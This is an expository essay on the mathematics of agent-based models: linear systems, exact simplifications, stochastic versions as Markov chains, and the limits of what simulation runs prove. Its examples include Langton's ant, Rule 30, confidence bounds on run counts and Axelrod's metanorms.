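For some kinds of rule, algebra gives the entire phase space. The best understood are linear systems, in which each agent's next state is a sum of its neighbours' states, each possibly multiplied by a constant. A matrix can represent the map of such a system, and in 1959 Bernard Elspas showed how to use it to find the number and length of all the system's cycles when each agent has a prime number of possible states.

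Laubenbacher and colleagues give an example with four agents, states 0 and 1, and arithmetic modulo 2. Agent 1 takes the sum of all four states, and each of the others adds agent 1's state to its own. The matrix is

A =
1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0
1 0 1 0
1 0 0 1

Multiplying it out modulo 2 shows that A³ = A². The configuration after three steps is therefore always the same as after two, so every run reaches a fixed point within two steps. For example, (1,0,0,0) goes to (1,1,1,1) and then to (0,0,0,0), where it stays. The four fixed points are the configurations in which agent 1 is at 0 and an even number of the others are at 1. A researcher could have checked all 16 starting configurations by hand, but the matrix calculation also works for systems whose phase spaces are too large to list.

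The majority rule is not linear, and Laubenbacher and colleagues report much less about nonlinear rules. One exception is a model whose agents have states 0 and 1 and take state 1 only if all their inputs are 1. The dependency graph alone then determines whether the model can oscillate. The graph divides into parts within which every agent can reach every other along the arrows. Every run ends at a fixed point exactly when the loop lengths in every part that contains loops have greatest common divisor 1. The two agents who copy each other form a single loop of length two, so they can oscillate. If the first agent's own state is also one of its inputs, the graph gains a loop of length one, the divisor drops to 1, and the agents can no longer oscillate.

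### Relating a simulation to a simpler one

Modellers often simplify a large simulation and hope that the small one behaves in the same way. The framework gives this hope an exact meaning. Let Φ be the map of the full model, Ψ the map of the simplified one, and F a function that turns each full configuration into a simplified one. The simplification is exact if

F(Φ(x)) = Ψ(F(x)) for every configuration x.

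The equation means that running the full model for one step and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then running the small model for one step. If it holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, so F maps every run of the full model to a run of the small one.

In the voting game, one might keep only the centre's preference and the number m of outer voters who prefer candidate 1, which reduces 32 configurations to 10. If the centre votes first, this simplification is exact, because the update depends on how many outer voters prefer candidate 1 but not on which ones. The centre's new preference is 1 if its current preference plus m is at least 3, and 0 otherwise. Then m becomes 4 if the centre's new preference is 1, and otherwise stays the same.

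It fails if b votes before the centre and the other three vote after. Suppose only the centre and one outer voter prefer candidate 1. If that outer voter is b, the centre counts only two preferences for candidate 1 and switches to 0, and candidate 0 wins. If it is c, b switches to 1 before the centre's turn, the centre counts three, and candidate 1 wins unanimously. Both starting configurations have the same simplified description, so no map Ψ can give the correct result for both.

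Laubenbacher and colleagues describe two ways of setting up such transformations. One requires only the equation above. The other, due to Laubenbacher and Bodo Pareigis, builds the transformation from local pieces: a map between the dependency graphs, maps between the agents' state sets, and a correspondence between the schedules. A theorem guarantees that these pieces produce a map between the phase spaces. The second approach is more technical, but it is attractive for large models because a modeller can check the pieces without computing either phase space.

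### Adding chance

Chance can naturally enter a finite dynamical system in two places. An agent can choose at random among several local functions, as a TRANSIMS car does when it sometimes slows down for no reason, or the program can draw a random order for updating the agents in each round. In either case, every step amounts to drawing a map at random from a collection and applying it to the current configuration.

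The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next configuration depend only on the current one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Discrete Agent-Based Models* (2014) explains that if the program draws each map independently of earlier draws and always with the same probabilities, the past can affect the next configuration only through the current one. The probability of going from x to y is the total probability of the maps that send x to y. In the voting game with a shuffled order, the starting configuration leads to a unanimous vote for candidate 1 with probability 0.6 and for candidate 0 with probability 0.2. Each of the four results in which a single outer voter chooses candidate 1 has probability 0.05.

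If agents remember the past, the configuration has to include what they remember, such as the last three prices if traders react to them. It can also include the internal state of the random number generator. A program with a fixed seed is then a deterministic system, and the Markov chain describes the ideal model that the program approximates.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Discrete Agent-Based Models* uses the voter model as its example. At each step, the program picks a random agent, which copies the colour of a random neighbour. Suppose there are three agents, all connected, and the first is white while the other two are black. There are six equally likely choices of an agent and a neighbour. Two of them make the first agent black, so the Markov chain moves to all black with probability 1/3. Two change nothing, so the chain stays put with probability 1/3. The other two each turn a different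 black agent white, so the chain moves to each of the two resulting configurations with probability 1/6.

A chain for 20 such agents has 1,048,576 configurations, but the number of black agents has only 21 possible values, so it is much easier to follow. This count is itself a Markov chain if all configurations with the same count have the same probability of moving to any given other count. Mathematicians call this condition lumpability, and it is the random version of the exact simplification above.

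The voter model satisfies this condition when every agent is equally likely to meet every other, but may not on a network. For example, suppose four agents form a ring and two of them are black. If the black agents are side by side, every agent has one neighbour of each colour, and the number of black agents changes with probability 1/2. If they are opposite each other, that number is certain to change, because every agent's neighbours are both of the other colour. The number of black agents therefore doesn't determine the probability that it will change. The SIR equations have a similar problem when infection spreads between neighbours.

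*Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models* (2012) cites Luis Izquierdo and colleagues, who in 2009 represented ten well-known social simulations, including Schelling's model and Sugarscape, as Markov chains. They relied mainly on numerical estimates of the transition probabilities. Laubenbacher and colleagues warn against treating these models only as Markov chains, because a table of transition probabilities does not show the dependency graph or the schedule, whose effects a researcher usually wants to understand. They also describe the theory of the stochastic systems as still at an early stage. *Introducing a Probabilistic Structure on Sequential Dynamical Systems* (2007) extends the transformations between sequential systems to stochastic ones.

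### Numbers, movement, birth and learning

Hinkelmann and colleagues assume in their translation that time advances in discrete steps and that every variable has finitely many possible values. They argue that the second assumption is only a minor restriction, because a computer can store only finitely many values.

This is true of the program but not always of the model its author had in mind. For example, under the rule "double x and drop the whole-number part", the exact model starting from 1/3 alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. A program that stores x to 50 binary digits loses one digit at each doubling, so every run reaches 0 within 50 steps. A theorem about the program's phase space would be correct but useless for understanding the intended model. Also, a variable stored in 64 bits has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and a polynomial over so many states may be no easier to study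 than the code.

Movement causes a different problem, because a moving agent's neighbours change. If the tokens on Schelling's checkerboard are the agents, any token could end up next to any other, so the dependency graph has to connect every pair. The theorem about schedules then gives only a trivial bound, the number of all possible orders. If the squares are the agents, their neighbours are fixed, but a move changes two squares, emptying one and filling another, and a local function can change only one agent's state.

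TRANSIMS avoids this problem by applying several cellular automata in sequence every second. One sets each car's speed, including any random slowing, and stores it in the car's cell. A later one moves the cars. By then the speeds are fixed, so the updates to the cell a car leaves and the cell it enters can both compute the move from the same configuration.

To represent births and deaths, the modeller can reserve a fixed number of places and give each an extra state meaning "unused". A birth fills an unused place, so the modeller must decide what happens when none are left. Carranza, Kapulkin and colleagues (2025), in *Categorical foundations of discrete dynamical systems*, avoid a fixed limit by allowing infinitely many configurations, but a run may then go on forever without repeating itself.

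The framework can represent agents that learn. A trader who replaces bad forecasting rules can have a fixed local function if the trader's state includes the current list of rules. This makes the set X enormous, and writing such a model as a finite dynamical system may not make anything easier to prove.

### Rival formalisms

Several older frameworks overlap with this one. Laubenbacher and colleagues show that Hopfield networks, simple models of memory in which each unit switches according to a weighted sum of its neighbours' states, are a special case. Computer scientists model network protocols as finite state machines that exchange messages over channels, and have used these models to prove that certain protocols never get stuck. In a Petri net, a transition can fire when it has enough tokens, and firing moves tokens between places. Carranza and colleagues point out that a Petri net alone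 does not determine the next configuration, because several transitions may be able to fire at once. Making it deterministic requires a rule for choosing among them, which is the same problem as choosing a schedule.

Adiga and colleagues call a later form of the framework "graph dynamical systems" and use it to compare models. They treat one system as the truth and another as a model inferred from data, then ask whether the two share a precisely stated property. If not, the inferred model fails to capture some aspect of the true system.

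Continuous-time models need another approach because they have no common step at which to apply Φ. In the agent-based epidemic model, for example, infections and recoveries happen at random moments. *A Fast Embedded Language for Continuous-Time Agent-Based Simulation* builds on continuous-time Markov chains, in which the waiting times between events are exponentially distributed. Its language lets modellers attach such waiting times to agents' decisions and use all the features of the Rust programming language. This makes realistic behaviour convenient to write, but arbitrary code in the decisions makes the model harder to analyse mathematically.

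As a more radical alternative, Istrate (2021), in *Models we Can Trust*, wants researchers to state their findings in temporal logic, which has symbols for "eventually" and "from now on". In his simplest example, every agent prefers state A to state B and switches to A when its turn comes. The finding "every agent will eventually be in state A" is false if the schedule never reaches one of the agents, even though it seems obvious. Trying to derive the finding from the rules reveals the missing assumption that every agent eventually gets a turn. Istrate calls the general method adversarial scheduling. Researchers look for a schedule that breaks the result, then use it to work out which schedules the result needs. In the voting game, an adversary can make candidate 0 win by letting the centre vote first.

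Istrate also borrows bisimulation from computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every move of the other, step by step, which makes precise the claim that two simulations behave alike. He presents these ideas as a research programme. He also reports that critics found earlier logical work on agents of little use for understanding or building agent systems, which is a reason for caution.

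Other researchers use category theory, which studies mathematical objects and the transformations between them. In Topos Institute's *Agent-based modeling via graph rewriting* (2023), a configuration is a graph with wolves and sheep at its points, and each rule replaces one pattern in the graph with another. Rules can add or remove animals, so the model needs no unused places for births and deaths. When a wolf and a sheep are at the same point, one rule removes the sheep and adds its energy to the wolf's. When two sheep are on ready grass, another rule adds a third, unless a wolf is within reach. A diagram of boxes and wires determines when the program tries each rule, so the schedule is an explicit part of the model.

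Since the rules and the diagram are data, other programs can inspect and transform them. The wolves and sheep in this example move, turn and starve in the same way, so its author wrote those rules for sheep and converted them automatically into rules for wolves. This removes one opportunity for copying mistakes, but it does not prove anything about how the wolves and sheep will behave in the long run.

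Baez (2023), in *Agent-Based Models (Part 2)*, announced a larger project of this kind with Nathaniel Osgood, Evan Patterson, Kris Brown and others. The team complained that agent-based models lack precise, publishable specifications and are hard to modify and reuse. They planned to spend six weeks together from May 2024 developing a mathematical framework and software that would generate simulation code from a model's specification. They intended to test them on models of whooping cough, Covid-19, diabetes, opioid-related harms and antimicrobial resistance. *Compositional System Dynamics* (September 2025) still described a categorical framework for agent-based and hybrid models as under development.

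Carranza, Laubenbacher and colleagues use category theory for a purpose closer to the original one, proving things about dynamics. Their transformations between systems satisfy the same equation as the exact simplifications above. Their main theorem concerns attractors, which include both fixed points and cycles. If the agents fall into two groups, and the first influences the second but not the other way round, one can find all the attractors of the whole system by finding those of the first group on its own, working out how the second group behaves when each of these drives it, and combining the results.

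Dividing the agents in this way can greatly reduce the number of configurations to examine. Forty agents with two states each have about 1.1 trillion configurations, while a group of 20 has about a million. If the first 20 agents settle into one of five fixed points, the researcher has to examine about six million configurations. These are a million for the first group and a million for the second group under each fixed point. The researcher can check whether such a division exists using only the dependency graph, which has 40 points. The voting game has no such division, because the centre and the outer voters all influence one another.

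## What a single run proves and what it leaves open

A finite dynamical system is an object that people can prove theorems about, but most researchers still learn about their models by running them. Laubenbacher and colleagues warn that the outcome of a simulation doesn't guarantee the phenomenon observed in it, unless the researchers set it up very carefully, because a programming error or an artefact of the model may be responsible. Even a perfect program would leave a gap between runs and formal properties, for the following reasons:

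1. A correct run computes one sequence of configurations exactly.
2. It therefore proves that this model, with this initial configuration, these parameters and this random seed, produces this outcome.
3. Most formal properties cover far more than that, such as every initial configuration, every parameter value, unlimited time or populations of unlimited size.
4. A finite set of runs covers all of these cases only if it exhausts them, or if somebody proves that the remaining cases follow from the ones that were run.

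So simulation results alone do not prove most formal properties.

### One path, computed exactly

If the program matches its specification and the computer works properly, a run is a long calculation. When model A produces result R, the run proves the statement "if A, then R". Shoukat and Moghadas call this a sufficiency theorem, since A is sufficient for R, and trace the idea to the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Axtell and Epstein, who built Sugarscape, helped popularize it in the social sciences.

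Shoukat and Moghadas offer the idea as a partial answer to critics who think that one run of a random model can't support any reliable conclusion. The answer works because the conclusion is so narrow. A has to contain everything the run depended on, including the seed, and the theorem does not show how much A could change before R stopped following from it.

Narrow theorems can still be important. Schelling's first checkerboard trial proved, with a single board, that strong segregation does not require a strong preference for one's own kind. But that was one of 3²⁰⁸, or about 10⁹⁹, possible boards, since each of the 208 squares can be vacant or hold either kind of token.

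Sometimes the narrowness of a single run does no harm. *Why Agents?* (Axtell, 2000) distinguishes three uses of agent models. In the simplest, equations describe the process completely and can be solved. When the solution is exact, the agent model is only a way of presenting results. In most other studies, the runs are the main evidence.

### Which claims runs can settle

How much a run can establish depends on the logical form of the claim.

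| Kind of claim | Example | What runs can do |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Light traffic on this network can turn into gridlock | One run that ends in gridlock proves it |
| Universal | Every initial board ends up segregated | One exception refutes it |
| Long-run | Once this jam clears, it never comes back | A run in which the jam returns refutes it, but a run in which it stays away does not prove it |
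| Growing size | The share of outbreaks that die out approaches 1/R0 as the population grows | No finite set of population sizes proves or refutes it |
| Probability | Candidate 1 wins at least half of all shuffled elections | One win shows that the probability is above zero, and many runs can estimate it |

While some cases remain untried, failing to find an example does not disprove a possibility claim, and failing to find an exception does not prove a universal one. Simulation is even less able to settle claims about what happens as a system grows, because a limit does not depend on any finite number of terms. Running an epidemic model at every population size up to a billion would still leave untested all the sizes that determine the limit.

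A finite run can show how a model will behave in the long run in one case, when the model is deterministic and returns to an earlier configuration. From then on, it repeats the same cycle. This does not work for a stochastic model, because its next random draws may be different.

Many claims combine several of these forms. For example, "From every starting state, the system eventually settles down" covers all starting states and unlimited time. A run that has not settled after a billion steps does not refute this claim, since the system might settle later. Runs alone may therefore be unable to prove or refute such a claim.

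### Langton's ant

The best-known open question about Langton's ant has this form. Christopher Langton introduced the model in 1986 in his work on artificial life. It has one moving agent, the ant, on an infinite square grid of white and black cells. At each step the ant turns right if its cell is white and left if it is black, switches that cell's colour, and moves forward one cell.

On an all-white grid, the ant first goes round a block of four cells. When it gets back to its first cell, which is now black, it turns left and leaves the block. In *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?*, Etse (2026) describes what follows. The pattern of colours shows rotational symmetry during the first 500 steps, and the ant then moves erratically until about step 10,000. After that it suddenly starts repeating a sequence of 104 steps, which moves it two cells further along a diagonal each time. Researchers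 call its trail a highway.

A finite run, combined with mathematical induction, can prove that a highway goes on forever. Suppose that during the run the cells the ant is about to use form a pattern, that the same pattern surrounds the ant again 104 steps later but shifted along the diagonal, and that all the cells ahead are white. The ant will then meet the same colours during the next 104 steps, make the same turns, and produce the pattern again. The same argument applies to every later repetition.

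In *Ants on the highway*, Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao (2024) used a version of this idea to detect highways automatically. They filled an 11×11 square at random, left the rest of the grid white, and ran the ant for 100,000 steps. They did this at least 100 million times, and the ant reached the highway of period 104 every time. The highway conjecture is that the ant reaches this highway from every finite start, meaning one in which all but finitely many cells have the same colour.

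There are 2¹²¹, or about 2.7 × 10³⁶, ways to colour an 11×11 square. If one in 100 million of them led to a different outcome, there would be more than 10²⁸ exceptions, and 100 million random runs would still have a 37 per cent chance of missing them all. There is also no limit to the number of larger patterns. Etse wrote in June 2026 that nobody had formally established the conjecture, and no proof or counterexample appears to have been published since.

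Mathematicians have proved that the ant never stays in a bounded region, whatever the initial colours. Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy published this result in 1992, and the proof is short. The ant makes a quarter turn at every step, so its moves are alternately horizontal and vertical. If we divide the grid into two sets of cells like a chessboard, the ant always enters the cells of one set horizontally and leaves them vertically, and does the opposite in the other set.

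If the ant stayed in a bounded region forever, it would visit some cells infinitely often and eventually visit no others. From then on, it could not visit the cell above or the cell to the left of the top cell in their leftmost column. If the ant enters this corner cell horizontally, it must come from the right and leave downwards, which is a left turn. But the cell changes colour at every visit, so next time the ant turns right and leaves upwards, which is impossible. If it enters vertically, it must come from below and leave to the right, and on the next visit it leaves to the left, which is also impossible.

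This proof covers every starting configuration and unlimited time, but it does not establish the highway conjecture, because an ant could wander ever farther away without ever settling into a repeating pattern.

### Ants with rarer habits

Related ants give some reason for caution. They move on cells with more than two colours, and a word made of Ls and Rs specifies the turn for each colour. The ant LLLR turns left on the first three colours and right on the fourth, and every visit changes the cell to the next colour in the cycle. Some researchers believed that every ant whose word is a string of Ls followed by one R has only one kind of highway. Lutfalla (2025), in *The LLLR generalised Langton's ant*, refuted this. LLLR reached a highway within 100,000 steps in all 288,358,500 runs, but in 0.12 per cent of them the highway had period 156 instead of 52. Someone who made only 500 runs would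 have about a 55 per cent chance of never seeing the period-156 highway.

A single run can miss rare outcomes. Gajardo and colleagues found that, of the runs in which the ant LLRL reached a highway, 99.9997 per cent ended on the same one. Four others shared the remaining 0.0003 per cent, and the rarest of these appeared about twice in a billion. A run can also stop too early. Only 23 per cent of LLRL's runs reached any highway within 100,000 steps, and from an all-white grid the ant needs 256,100. Another ant, LLRLRL, has infinitely many highways, but from an all-white grid it had not reached one after ten billion steps, and that run doesn't show whether it ever will.

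The highway conjecture is false as a general claim about ants, because some ants do not always end on a highway. LLRR has been proved never to build one from an all-white grid. Lutfalla (2025), in *Sideways on the highways*, presents two more ants, LLRRRL and LLRLRLL, that build highways from some finite starts but develop other kinds of lasting behaviour from others.

This doesn't refute the conjecture for Langton's original ant, but it makes the 100 million successes less convincing, because a very similar model has exceptions that a search of that size could easily miss. Gajardo and colleagues draw the same lesson, and think the original ant may also have other behaviours too rare for anyone to have found.

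Gajardo, Moreira and Goles point out in *Complexity of Langton's Ant* that if the conjecture were proved, one could answer any question about a finite starting configuration by running the ant until the highway appeared, because everything after that is easy to predict. Without a proof, nobody knows whether such a run will always end.

### A theorem about every finite start

A recent result about Rule 30 covers infinitely many starts and unlimited time. Rule 30 is a cellular automaton on an infinite row of cells, each 0 or 1, which all update at once:

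new state = left neighbour XOR (own state OR right neighbour)

Here "a OR b" is 1 if at least one of the two is 1, and "a XOR b" is 1 if exactly one is. Starting from a single 1, with each new row written below the last, the automaton produces a triangle whose centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and looks random from then on. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered prizes for answers to three questions about this column. The first is whether the column ever becomes periodic. It does not in the first billion steps, but Wolfram notes that only a proof can establish that it never will.

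A billion steps are enough to rule out many repeating patterns, because a pattern fails as soon as one cell differs from it. A finite run can even prove something about the whole infinite column. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers finite automata that read the binary digits of a step number, lowest digit first, and then output the state of the centre cell at that step. The paper uses the first 131,072 cells to prove that any such automaton needs at least 8,191 states to generate the column. It finds 8,191 initial strings of digits, any two of which lead to different outputs for some choice of the same further digits, so the automaton must be in a different state after each string. Later cells cannot change those outputs, so the bound holds for the whole column. The column could still fit an automaton with more states, or be periodic with a very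 long period.

In September 2026, Condrey proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column ever becomes constant if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of 1s.

Suppose a column stays at 0 from some moment on. Its left and right neighbours must then always be equal, so that they cancel in the rule. The right neighbour has a 0 on its left, so its new state is "own state OR the state of its own right neighbour", and once it becomes 1 it remains 1.

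If the right neighbour ever becomes 1, the left neighbour is also 1 from then on. The rule then forces the columns further left to alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. The row would have to contain infinitely many 1s, which is impossible because a finite start can spread by only one cell in each direction per step. If the right neighbour never becomes 1, the rule forces every cell in the row to be 0, which is also impossible because the leftmost 1 always creates a new 1 on its left.

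A column that stayed at 1 would force the column on its left to stay at 0, which no column can do. Condrey notes that a theorem Erica Jen published in 1986 had already ruled out a column that stays at 1.

Condrey also found that if all the 1s in the initial row lie within w cells of the centre, the centre column can stay constant for at most w + 2 rows, and that some initial rows reach this limit. So for a run of any length, even a million rows, there is an initial row with finitely many 1s that keeps the centre column constant throughout. Someone who looked only at that run might wrongly conclude that the column stays constant forever.

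The same claim is false for Rule 90, in which a cell becomes 1 when its two neighbours differ. If the run starts with two 1s separated by a single 0, the pattern stays symmetrical, so the centre cell's neighbours are always equal and the cell stays at 0.

Condrey's theorem leaves open whether a column of Rule 30 can settle into a pattern of period two or more, so the first prize question is still unanswered. In October 2026, the *Rule 30* page of the hobby project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler listed all three prize questions as open.

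### Checking every case

Simulations sometimes prove universal claims. Going through all 120 voting orders in the voting game was a proof, because there were no others.

Etse did this on a much larger scale to find how long Langton's ant can stay inside a rectangle. A 9×9 square has 2⁸¹ (about 2.4 × 10²⁴) possible colourings, too many to run one by one. But the initial colour of a cell matters only when the ant first gets there, so Etse's program splits a run in two each time the ant reaches a new cell. All colourings that agree on the cells visited so far then share one calculation. Etse found that the ant always leaves the square within 679 steps.

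That is a theorem if the program is correct. The earlier published list of these values was off by one for the 7×7 square, and Etse corrected it.

Exhaustive checks also leave open what happens at larger sizes. For rectangles with four rows and four, five, six and seven columns, the longest stays are 46, 64, 86 and 104 steps. With eight columns, the longest stay is 146 steps, not the 126 suggested by the earlier differences of 18, 22 and 18. With two rows, however, the longest stay grows by exactly six steps for every extra column, and Etse proved that it always will.

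Etse combines the two methods for squares, using exact values for small squares and an induction from each square to the one that surrounds it to prove that the ant leaves any n×n square within (n + 1)! steps. For n = 9 the bound is 3,628,800, which is very loose compared with 679, but it holds for every n.

### Evidence short of proof

A claim can be very well supported without a proof, and 100 million runs ending in highways do make the highway conjecture more believable. How much more depends on whether the tested starts are typical of the untested ones. The conjecture covers both random 11×11 patterns and large, carefully arranged ones, and the first are a poor guide to the second.

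Long lists of confirmed cases have misled mathematicians before. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeated factors separately). The conjecture holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one.

However, researchers often do not need a universal claim. A traffic planner wants to know what will usually happen on a particular network, and a large sample of runs can estimate this with a margin of error. It is a mistake to treat that estimate as a claim about every possible case.

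Philosophers disagree about whether simulation runs are experiments. Claus Beisbart and John Norton argue in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* (2012) that even a simulation full of random draws only derives conclusions from its assumptions. Unlike an experiment, a run cannot bring in new information from the world. Eric Winsberg, in *Science in the Age of Computer Simulation* (2010), puts more weight on what researchers who run simulations do in practice. Like experimenters, they compare their results with known cases, look for artefacts, and build trust in their methods over time.

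Beisbart and Norton seem right that the result of a run is justified as the conclusion of an argument. The highway surprised people, but it follows entirely from the ant's rules. Winsberg's comparison with experiments better describes how researchers come to trust a program too long for anyone to check line by line. On either view, a single run does not prove a general property. If the run is an argument, its conclusion concerns only that run, and if it is an experiment, generalising from it is ordinary induction.

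### Growing and explaining

Some modellers value runs more as explanations than as proofs. Epstein's (1999) motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it", where growing a pattern means showing that agents following local rules can produce it. The motto makes growing a pattern necessary for explaining it, but not sufficient. Langton's ant shows why it should not be sufficient, since people have grown its highway more than 100 million times and still cannot explain why it keeps appearing.

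The claim that explaining a phenomenon requires growing it in a simulation is harder to defend. The corner-cell argument explains why the ant always escapes, and the final-size equation explains how large an epidemic becomes, both without a simulation.

Epstein could reply that both explanations derive the overall result from what individuals do, which amounts to growing it on paper. The motto is more plausible on that reading, but then a proof satisfies it as well as a run does.

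## What many runs can show about probabilities and the long run

One run of a stochastic model proves that its outcome is possible. Many runs can show how probable the outcome is if they are independent, meaning that the program starts each one afresh with a different random seed. For example, if candidate 1 wins 443 of 738 runs of the five-voter election, with the order of voting shuffled each time, the estimated probability of a win is 0.60. An estimate from a sample is rarely exact, but mathematicians can bound its likely error.

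### How many runs are enough

Let p be the true probability of an outcome and p̂ the share of n independent runs in which it occurs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is off by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. A margin of 0.05 then requires 738 runs, the figure given in UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals*, a page of documentation for a model-checking tool. A margin of 0.01 requires 18,445, since a margin five times smaller needs 25 times as many runs. Increasing the confidence adds far fewer runs. Going from 95 to 99.9 per cent at a margin of 0.05 raises the number from 738 to 1,521.

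In the election, 738 runs with an estimate of 0.60 give a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.65, which is enough to reject the idea that the two candidates are equally likely to win. The 95 per cent applies to the method rather than to this particular interval. If many people each made 738 runs, at most about one in twenty would get an interval that missed the true value.

The formula does not include the number of agents or configurations, so a model of a whole city needs no more runs than a model of five voters, although each run takes far longer. Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model*, call this the main advantage of sampling over exhaustive methods. However, sampling gives only an approximate answer.

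Hoeffding's bound also applies to averages of quantities that vary between 0 and 1, so it requires more runs than necessary for yes-or-no outcomes. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probabilities for these outcomes. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate that it needs at most 9,701 runs for a margin of 0.01, about half as many as Hoeffding's bound. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a proof that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's.

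Suppose a traffic model produces no gridlock in 1,000 independent runs. If the true probability of gridlock were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. So at 95 per cent confidence, the gridlock rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or roughly one day a year if each run represents a day. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n runs without a failure. Hoeffding's bound is much looser for rare outcomes and would allow a rate of up to 4.3 per cent from the same runs.

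### Transients that look like steady states

A probability estimated from 100-step runs describes only the first 100 steps. Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2021) distinguish transient properties from steady-state properties in *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*. A transient property is the expected value of an output at a given time, such as unemployment in the fortieth quarter. A steady-state property is the value, if any, that this expectation approaches over time. The early period, in which the starting configuration still affects the output, is called the transient or warm-up.

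A stochastic model is ergodic if its long-run averages do not depend on where it started. The voter model is not ergodic, because it ends up all black or all white and then never changes. If two of three connected agents start black, all three end up black with probability 2/3. The final share of black agents therefore averages about 2/3 over many runs, but each run eventually settles at 0 or 1.

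Even an ergodic model can stay for a long time in a condition that it will eventually leave. If the chance of leaving is one in 100,000 at each step, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that five runs of 100 steps will show no departure. A run of a million steps will almost certainly show one. Someone who saw only the short runs could wrongly conclude that the condition is permanent, and repeating them with new seeds would usually seem to confirm this.

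In 2014, Kets and colleagues simulated a prediction market in which three traders repeatedly bet on an event with a fixed true probability, which they believed to be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. Kets and colleagues made 1,000 runs of 100,000 rounds, discarded the first 90,000 rounds of each as warm-up, and averaged the rest. When Vandin and colleagues repeated this with a true probability of 0.6, the traders held about 9, 52 and 39 per cent of the wealth. However, Bottazzi and Giachini had already proved that at most two traders can keep any wealth in the long run. Vandin and colleagues estimated the warm-up automatically and found that it lasted more than four million rounds and that the long-run shares were 0, 67 and 33 per cent, which agrees with the theory.

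The betting rule explains why the warm-up is so long. It multiplies a trader's wealth by 0.99 + 0.01 × (belief/price) if the event happens, and by 0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − belief)/(1 − price) if it doesn't. At a price of 0.6, these factors are 0.995 and 1.0075 for the trader whose belief is 0.3. The event happens six times in ten, so the gains nearly cancel the losses, and in a typical run this trader's wealth halves only about every 37,000 rounds.

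The 1,000 runs still gave very precise results. No 90 per cent confidence interval for wealth was wider than 0.0025, but the first trader's estimated share was about 0.09 too high. More runs would have narrowed the intervals around the same wrong values, because every run had the same bias.

### Axelrod's metanorms

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a simulation to study how a group can sustain a norm when punishing offenders is costly. His answer was a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who fail to punish. Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt his model. It has 20 agents, each with a boldness and a vengefulness between 0 and 1, in steps of 1/7. The rules are as follows:

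1. In each round, every agent has one chance to defect. The program draws a probability S, between 0 and 1, that any given other agent will see the defection. The agent defects if its boldness is greater than S, which earns it 3 points and costs every other agent 1 point.
2. An agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. This costs the defector 9 points and the punisher 2.
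3. If an agent sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the other 18 agents may notice this, again with probability S, and punish the non-punisher on the same terms. This is the metanorm.
4. After four rounds the agents reproduce. Those at least one standard deviation above the average score leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. The program stores each agent's two traits as six bits, and each bit flips with probability 0.01 when copied.

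Axelrod first made five runs of 100 generations without the metanorm. These runs ended in three different ways, but he correctly concluded that the norm would usually collapse, leaving agents bold and unwilling to punish. With the metanorm, all five runs of 100 generations ended with low boldness and high vengefulness. He inferred that metanorms can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

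Five successes out of five are weak evidence even about generation 100, since by the reasoning used for gridlock they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. Axelrod nevertheless turned out to be right about that generation. Galán and Izquierdo made 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, and the norm was almost always in place at generation 100 but usually collapsed in the longer run. Their experiment covered about two million times as many generations as Axelrod's five runs, and they stress that nobody had the computing power for it in 1986.

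The payoffs explain how a norm that looks secure can fail. Suppose every agent is fully vengeful. An agent that defects when the chance of being seen is S expects to score 3 − 171S, because each of 19 others may take 9 points from it. Each of those others expects −1 − 2S, from the harm done and the cost of punishing. The defector comes out ahead by

(3 − 171S) − (−1 − 2S) = 4 − 169S

An agent therefore gains by defecting only if S is below 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent. In a simplified mathematical version of the model, with continuous traits, Galán and Izquierdo found one stable state with boldness exactly 4/169 and vengefulness 1, and another with boldness 1 and vengefulness 0.

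In the first of these states, defections are rare and almost nobody sees them, so an agent that would not punish is hardly ever caught. Vengefulness can then drift down by chance. If it falls far enough, a bold mutant can defect without being punished, and its descendants take over. Returning to the first state is harder, because a lone vengeful agent among 19 bold ones loses points by punishing them all and usually ends up with fewer than they do.

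### Why the start cannot matter in the long run

Galán and Izquierdo also proved that the model is a Markov chain, because the next generation depends only on the current one and fresh random draws. If a state lists every agent's strategy, the chain has 64²⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, since each of the 20 agents has 64 possible strategies.

Mutation can turn the 120 copied bits into any other 120 bits, whichever agents reproduce. Even the least likely case, in which every bit flips, has probability 0.01¹²⁰, which is greater than zero. The model can therefore go from any state to any other in a single generation. This makes the chain irreducible (every state is reachable from every other) and aperiodic (returns to a state are not limited to multiples of some number greater than 1). By a standard theorem, a finite chain with both properties has exactly one set of long-run probabilities, all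 positive, whatever its starting state.

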